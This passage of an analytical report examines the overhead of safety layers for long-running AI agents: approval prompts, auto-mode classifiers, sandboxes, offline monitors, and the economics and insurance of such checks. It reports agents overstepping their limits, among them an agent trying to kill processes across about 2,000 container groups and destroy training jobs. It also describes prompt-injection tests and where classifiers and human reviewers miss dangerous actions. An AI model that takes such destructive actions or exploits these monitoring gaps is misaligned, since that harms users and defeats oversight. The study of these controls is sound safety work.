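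| Looks in every half hour | Done in 90 hours | Done in 9 hours |
| Is asleep | Stops after 2 minutes | Stops after 20 minutes |

Human approval therefore limits what an agent can do more on long tasks than on short ones. Prompts do no harm to a two-minute task that the user watches, but they prevent an agent from finishing a six-hour task by morning while the user is asleep. Removing 90% of the prompts does not change that, because a single unanswered prompt stops the run.

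*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier makes the approval decisions and a blocked agent usually tries another approach. He has since run an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which produced three proposed code changes.

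A sandbox can also remove the need for approval prompts, because an agent that cannot reach anything valuable needs less permission. But many tasks need things a sandbox blocks, and Anthropic notes that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Longer tasks probably run into this more often, since they have more chances to need a package, a website or a colleague's server.

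### How closely people read prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At 30 approval prompts an hour, that would be 600 decisions a week. The 97% approval rate mentioned above suggests that people make many of these decisions without much thought. An earlier Anthropic article reported a rate of 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. In a conversation published by the programmer Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team recalled that when the product was new, they read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no, then stepped back as the models improved. Users still object when the question seems worth their time. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

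An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence because the right answer is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester rejected a command that the classifier had allowed.

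Longer sessions made the human reviewers worse at stopping dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At 30 prompts an hour, a user would reach the fiftieth prompt in an hour and 40 minutes, and more than 70% of the prompts in a six-hour task would come after that.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. People who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how much harmless work either reviewer would have stopped.

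The auto mode classifier reads only part of the record, whereas the monitors discussed earlier, which missed more in long records, were given hundreds of thousands of tokens. This difference may explain why the classifier's performance stayed steady. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps partly because a longer record is harder to read.

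### Approval habits change with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give its agents, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to Blockchain.News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

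One explanation is that experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. This suits longer tasks better because the agent keeps working while the user is away. The figures fit other explanations too. As The Greek Courier notes, manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people gradually adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt.

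Long unattended runs were rare at that time. According to the notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the median turn, an unbroken stretch of work by the agent, lasted 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The Decoder describes the rise as steady and lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes.

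Many users have also changed their settings to let agents do more without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

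### Classifiers in place of prompts

Auto mode's classifier checks shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip it, because they either change nothing or are easy to undo with version control. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding.

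Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | False alarms | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. There were only 52 cases, so the true rate of wrong approvals could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

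False alarms matter more on long runs, but how much more depends on how well the agent recovers. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to "a single retry" and the agent usually finds an alternative. The next table shows the share of otherwise successful runs that false alarms would ruin, assuming the alarms are independent and occur at the 0.4% rate.

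| Share of false alarms that ruin the run | 50 checked actions | 500 checked actions | 5,000 checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| One in 10 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| One in 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

"Usually" could describe either of the last two rows, which differ by 16 percentage points on a run of 500 actions. A developer would learn more about how much such a classifier reduces an agent's capability by measuring this share than by measuring the false-alarm rate more exactly.

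The harness also limits the number of blocked actions, and this limit stays the same however long the task is. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the run if there is no user interface. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions on average. With the first stage alone, they would reach 20 after only about 235. The second stage is therefore a convenience in a short session but nearly essential in a long unattended run.

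Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance at these rates. They are much more likely when the task needs something the classifier forbids and the agent keeps trying variations. A longer task has more places where that could happen.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran both products ten times through each of 72 scenarios in which outside content contained malicious instructions. With full access and no reviewer, 19.0% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review reduced this to 5.8%. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it. Most of the difference between the companies therefore comes from the models, since Anthropic's resisted almost every attack without auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review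 shortly before the results came out. The test covered only attacks, so it does not show how often either reviewer interferes with ordinary work.

### What usage figures leave open

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic adds that users at business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These figures suggest that replacing human approval with a classifier raises output, but they don't include agents running with no checks, so they don't show how much the classifier reduces capability. Customers who adopted auto mode early may also have already been heavier users of agents.

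The safety figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But some users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if people and classifiers were equally good at preventing it.

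Users also choose which tasks to run unattended overnight. At Nuro, these are tasks with a clear numerical measure, such as reducing a program's memory use, so the agent can track its own progress. Because these tasks have a built-in correctness check, success on them is a poor guide to how an agent would do on a six-hour task without one. Zhou still reviews by hand any comments the agent makes on a colleague's code, and an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

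About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. That may be true, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented among its own staff. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of software containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Blocking this clearly saved a great deal of work, but Anthropic gives no similar list of useful work that the classifier stopped. A company could learn more by randomly assigning users who have no preferred mode to different modes and comparing how many tasks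 they finish at each length.

### A thousand agents for 28.7 hours

The largest published run under layered controls is an experiment at Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, which could not reach the internet. Shell commands and file edits had to pass a classifier before they took effect, and an offline monitor also read through the whole team's activity.

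Human approval would have been impractical at this scale. If each agent had asked for approval 30 times an hour, the team of agents would have produced about 860,000 requests. Answering them at ten seconds each would have taken more than 80 people working without a break for the whole run. Nobody steered the agents either. The harness automatically sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

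Sandboxing the agents in separate virtual machines also removed a limit on how many could run at once. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The isolation made it harder for the agents to share work, so the researchers gave them a common database and code repository that the agents could reach only through a gateway.

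An earlier team of dozens of agents took 11 days to prove the theorem, with a researcher directing them and a specialised platform coordinating their work. The new run used a third as many output tokens, but its agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas proved in the earlier project, so the reduction is not evidence that the safety layers saved tokens. Anthropic did not report a run without those layers, so their effect on speed or success is unknown.

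Agents working on formal proofs are also unusually easy to confine. The sandbox contained the proof checker and its mathematical library, so the agents had little need for the internet, and a program could verify every result. The run shows that a very long task can succeed under strict limits when the sandbox contains everything the agents need. An agent that has to negotiate with suppliers for 28 hours would be much harder to isolate.

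### Monitors that only read

In Martin's experiment, the classifier sits in the path of each action, so every false alarm interrupts an agent. The offline monitor reads a copy of the record, so however many harmless actions it flags, it cannot change whether the task succeeds unless someone acts on its warnings. Until then, it uses only computing and reviewers' time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise lists blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

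Those costs still grow with the amount of work. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that, in March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. By October it had a system with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a response by people. The order suggests that checks that need little compute handle most of the activity and pass on only what looks suspicious, as in the two stages of auto mode.

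Without automated stages, human review would become the bottleneck again. If the 1,000 agents took 860,000 actions and a monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, people would have about 3,400 flags to examine. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 290 hours, for a run that lasted less than 29 hours.

A slow monitor can be more useful on a long task than on a short one, provided that the damage is still reversible. If a warning reaches a reviewer half an hour after the agent's action, a two-minute task has already finished, but a six-hour run may have hours left, so the reviewer can stop it before the agent builds further on the problem.

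## What this means for adoption

Developers and users can usually switch off a safety layer, and the standard worry is that competition will push them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to rivals that put speed first, and companies in general have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people or is hard to trace.

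Some argue that companies adopt certain safety measures out of self-interest, because those measures make AI systems better at their work. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made chatbots less toxic and much more useful, and the leading developers all adopted it. If a safety layer made agents safer and more useful too, a company that dropped it would fall behind its competitors.

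Critics object that the performance benefit comes from the technique, not from the safety check. For example, an agent performs better when it considers whether each action will work before taking it. Having it also consider whether the action is ethical makes it slightly slower.

They also point out that a safety measure has a negative tax only if spending the same money elsewhere would not have added more capability. And human feedback teaches a model to avoid what raters recognise as bad, which may hide failures instead of removing them.

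The first two objections apply directly to safety scaffolding. The first concerns the difference between correctness checks and harm checks, and the second the need to compare agents at equal budgets.

### A break-even rule

A company gains by adding a safety layer when

Δ × *V* + *s* × *H* > *C*.

Here Δ is the change in the success rate, *V* is what a successful task is worth to the company, *H* is the average harm the layer prevents per task, *s* is the share of that harm the company would have borne, and *C* is the layer's overhead per task.

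This example uses the better check from the one-step model with an agent that slips on 1% of steps, and leaves harm aside for now. If a task's value is proportional to its number of steps, the company should pay at most a fraction Δ of a step's value per step.

| Steps | Added success | Affordable price per step, if value grows with steps | Affordable price per step, if every task is worth the same |
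|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points | 0.014 of a step's value | 0.14% of the task's value |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 0.061 of a step's value | 0.06% of the task's value |
| 500 | 0.8 points | 0.008 of a step's value | 0.0015% of the task's value |

In the third column, where value grows with task length, the company can afford to pay about four times as much per step at 100 steps as at 10. If a long task is worth no more than a short one, the affordable price instead falls by more than half. It also falls at 500 steps in both columns, because the agent nearly always fails with or without the check. If the agent made a mistake on only 0.1% of steps, the same check would lower its success rate, so the company should not use it even if it were free.

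A check that lowers success is especially hard to justify on long tasks. In the one-step model, a check with 2% false alarms loses the company half a step's value on an average ten-step task and about 16 steps' value on a hundred-step task. To offset the loss, the check would have to prevent about 31 times as much harm on the longer task, which is only ten times as long.

The rule also applies to some of the layers described earlier. The last column gives the value a successful task must have, relative to the cost of running the agent once without the layer.

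| Layer and benchmark | Change in success | Change in cost | A success must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHorizon-Harness, Terminal-Bench | +7.5 points | −24% | Any amount |
| LongHorizon-Harness, WeaveBench | +28.9 points | +130% | 4.5 runs |
| SWE-Verifier, SWE-bench Verified | +1.7 points | +9% | 5.3 runs |
| Choosing among three attempts, SWE-bench Verified | +0.4 points | +250% | About 600 runs |

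These figures are rough. The first two rows use tokens as a stand-in for money, the third leaves out the small verifier's own computing, and the gain in the last row could be due to chance. Still, most of the thresholds are low. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) said that their agents cost a negligible amount to run compared with the experts who would otherwise do the work. For teams like these, whether a check is worth adopting will rarely depend on the computing it uses and is more likely to depend on lost successes and human time.

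### When people check the work

One argument is that human review, not computing, is the main cost of using agents for long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 80 steps to do what a person does in an hour. At 22 cents a step, the agent costs about $18. If checking the work takes a fifth of an hour and the reviewer costs $150 an hour, the review costs $30. Both costs recur with every attempt, so review makes up 63% of the total however often the agent fails.

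Under these assumptions, the agent must succeed more than 20% of the time to be worth using, even if computing is free. At a lower success rate, the company would spend more on reviewing failed attempts than on having a person do the task.

A safety layer can therefore pay for itself without improving the agent's work. If an agent succeeds half the time on a 40-hour task and each attempt takes eight hours to review, the reviewer spends 16 hours per success. An automatic check that rejected 80% of the failed attempts before review, and no good ones, would cut this to 9.6 hours and save the company $960 per success. In the break-even rule, this saving would count as a negative overhead.

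The argument is weak where it assumes that review takes a fifth of the working time. For a formal proof, a program does nearly all the checking. At the other extreme, Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. A longer review would not necessarily catch those mistakes.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, draw a more worrying conclusion from the same imbalance. In their model, automation keeps getting cheaper, but people's time still limits how much they can check. Companies then find it profitable to use work that nobody has verified, and other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Their model is theoretical, but users already face a similar temptation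 with approval prompts.

### Spending more on fewer actions

Another answer to the worry about competition is to use expensive safeguards only for the few actions that could do serious damage. If 0.1% of actions need a safeguard that makes them 100 times as expensive, the total cost rises by about 10%. The safeguard might be a slower, more thoroughly tested model, or several models that must agree.

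Companies already let only a few employees move money out of the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. Similarly, four of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or making a payment. In the failed run where an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner", only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

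But the saving depends on identifying the risky actions accurately. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, would send about four harmless actions to the expensive safeguard for every risky one. The total cost would then rise by about 50% instead of 10%. With the 8.5% rate of auto mode's first stage alone, the total cost would be more than nine times what it would be without the safeguard.

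A classifier would also miss some dangerous actions, and could miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look routine, like the leak through a shared folder.

Concentrating safeguards on risky actions also changes how their overhead relates to task length. If 0.1% of actions are risky, a five-step task has a 0.5% chance of including one, while a 500-step task has a 39% chance. The average overhead per step is the same, but if the safeguard is a person's approval, almost no five-step tasks have to wait for it, while about four in ten 500-step tasks do.

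### Would companies skip the checks that protect others?

The strongest objection to relying on self-interest is that companies will adopt the checks that raise success rates and skip those that only prevent harm to other people.

For example, suppose an agent leaks customers' records once in 10,000 runs, and each leak does $50,000 of harm. The average harm is $5 per run, so a check that prevented the leaks for $2 per run would save society $3 per run. But a company that bears only 20% of the harm would spend $2 per run to save $1. It would have to bear at least 40% of the harm to break even. Longer tasks do not change this threshold if the chance of a leak and the cost of checking both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

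The objection is weaker where the two kinds of check overlap. For example, the guard that restored forgotten safety rules raised overall success for five of seven models. An agent that deletes the wrong data usually fails its user and also harms someone else, so a company has its own reason to prevent that.

The overlap disappears when the harmful action helps the agent finish the task, as the invented customer identifiers did in *The Verifier Tax*. Blocking the action protects the customer whose account the agent would have opened, but it can prevent the agent from completing the company's task.

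A company that already pays for a verifier might need only a few extra tokens to add a question about harm, though false alarms from the harm check could still stop good work. But the two checks sometimes need different designs, since Anthropic designed its classifier to ignore the tool output that a correctness verifier often needs.

Users may also adopt harm checks because they replace something more burdensome. Auto mode, for example, spares users from answering approval prompts, though it offers less to those who had already turned permission checks off.

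Protecting against agents that are themselves hostile adds further expense. *Control Tax* (Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the operational and financial cost of this oversight.

### What companies have built

The survey by Pan and colleagues gives some evidence of what companies do in practice. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues received responses from 306 people who build agents, and they focused on 86 systems in use or on trial. They also interviewed 20 teams.

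Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps an agent took before a person stepped in, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five. The teams had deliberately given up some capability to make their agents easier to control. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that companies drop any safeguard that limits what an agent can do.

Their motive was mostly reliability, however. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Teams said in interviews that they put quality ahead of security and got much of their security as a by-product of other restrictions. For example, one company's agent could investigate faults and write reports for engineers but could not change the live system, which prevents both honest mistakes and sabotage.

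An agent with read-only access may still leak what it has read, and 69% of agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. So the results fit the objection fairly well, because companies adopted protection that also made their agents reliable, while dedicated security measures lagged behind. However, the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and today's more capable agents may have more autonomy.

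The agent index points the same way. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025:

| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one standard, such as SOC 2 for data security | 25 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
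| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |

Developers may document compliance so often because business customers ask for it before they buy. If so, procurement rules can make a safeguard worth paying for, but mainly if it protects the buyer. Companies may also have safeguards they don't describe publicly, so the index can't show how many agents run without them.

Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules. HubSpot's platform required approval for actions by default, but agents that started automatically could run without it. So the business decides whether to accept the overhead, even when the harm would fall on its customers.

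In Cleanlab's survey *AI Agents in Production 2025*, fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their monitoring and guardrail products, and 63% of enterprises planned to improve monitoring and evaluation within a year. Companies may not follow through on these plans, and Cleanlab has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells products for making AI reliable.

### Who pays for the harm

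The share of harm that a company bears depends on its reputation, the law and its insurance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells a language model to several competing businesses, and the business that used the language model pays when it causes an accident.

In this model, competition makes the businesses invest more in safety. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The rivals respond by investing too, until all of them spend more than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

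This result covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. It relies on two favourable assumptions: that the businesses bear the cost of accidents, and that investing in safety never makes the model less useful. The second assumption rules out any loss of capability from the start.

Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents, because the insurer covers the cost. But US insurers are becoming less willing to cover harm caused by generative AI. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more of them are applying to use three standard clauses that exclude this harm from business liability policies. A company without cover has to pay for the harm itself, so it has more reason to prevent it.

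Other insurers are selling separate cover, such as the policy for smaller businesses described in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). The startup Harbor wants to combine insurance with safety scaffolding. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining losses. An insurer that does both has a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for, including harm to third parties.

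An insurer can also require safeguards as a condition of cover, or charge less to customers who use them. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* compares this with cyber insurance, which already sets minimum requirements. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that underwriters now look for records of what an AI system did and for a person who can override it. But Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a policy that required only human approval could reward one of the weaker safeguards.

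Liability does not always lead to more safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies bury the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. A monitor produces a lot of such evidence, which could make a company reluctant to run one.

Responsibility for an accident may also be unclear. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the agent's developer and the developer says the business set the agent up wrongly. If each expects the other to pay, neither has much reason to add the check.

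### Longer tasks, wider access

A check that makes agents more reliable also changes what people trust them to do. The teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues limited their agents' steps partly because the problems were complex and the agents' plans were unpredictable. Many teams would probably relax those limits if their agents were more reliable.

Suppose a safety layer repaired 90% of an agent's errors, letting it handle tasks ten times as long, and also halved the chance of a harmful action at each step. If a company then assigned those longer tasks, the average task would include five times as many harmful actions. Total harm would fall only if the company's agents took less than twice as many steps overall.

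Longer tasks often require wider access too. An agent needs only a few files to correct one function, but to move a company to a new database it may need customer records and permission to delete the old copy. If tasks become ten times as long, a safety layer has to make each step one-tenth as likely to cause harm just to keep the number of harmful actions per task constant. If each harmful action can also do more damage, the risk per step has to fall further to keep the expected damage per task from rising.
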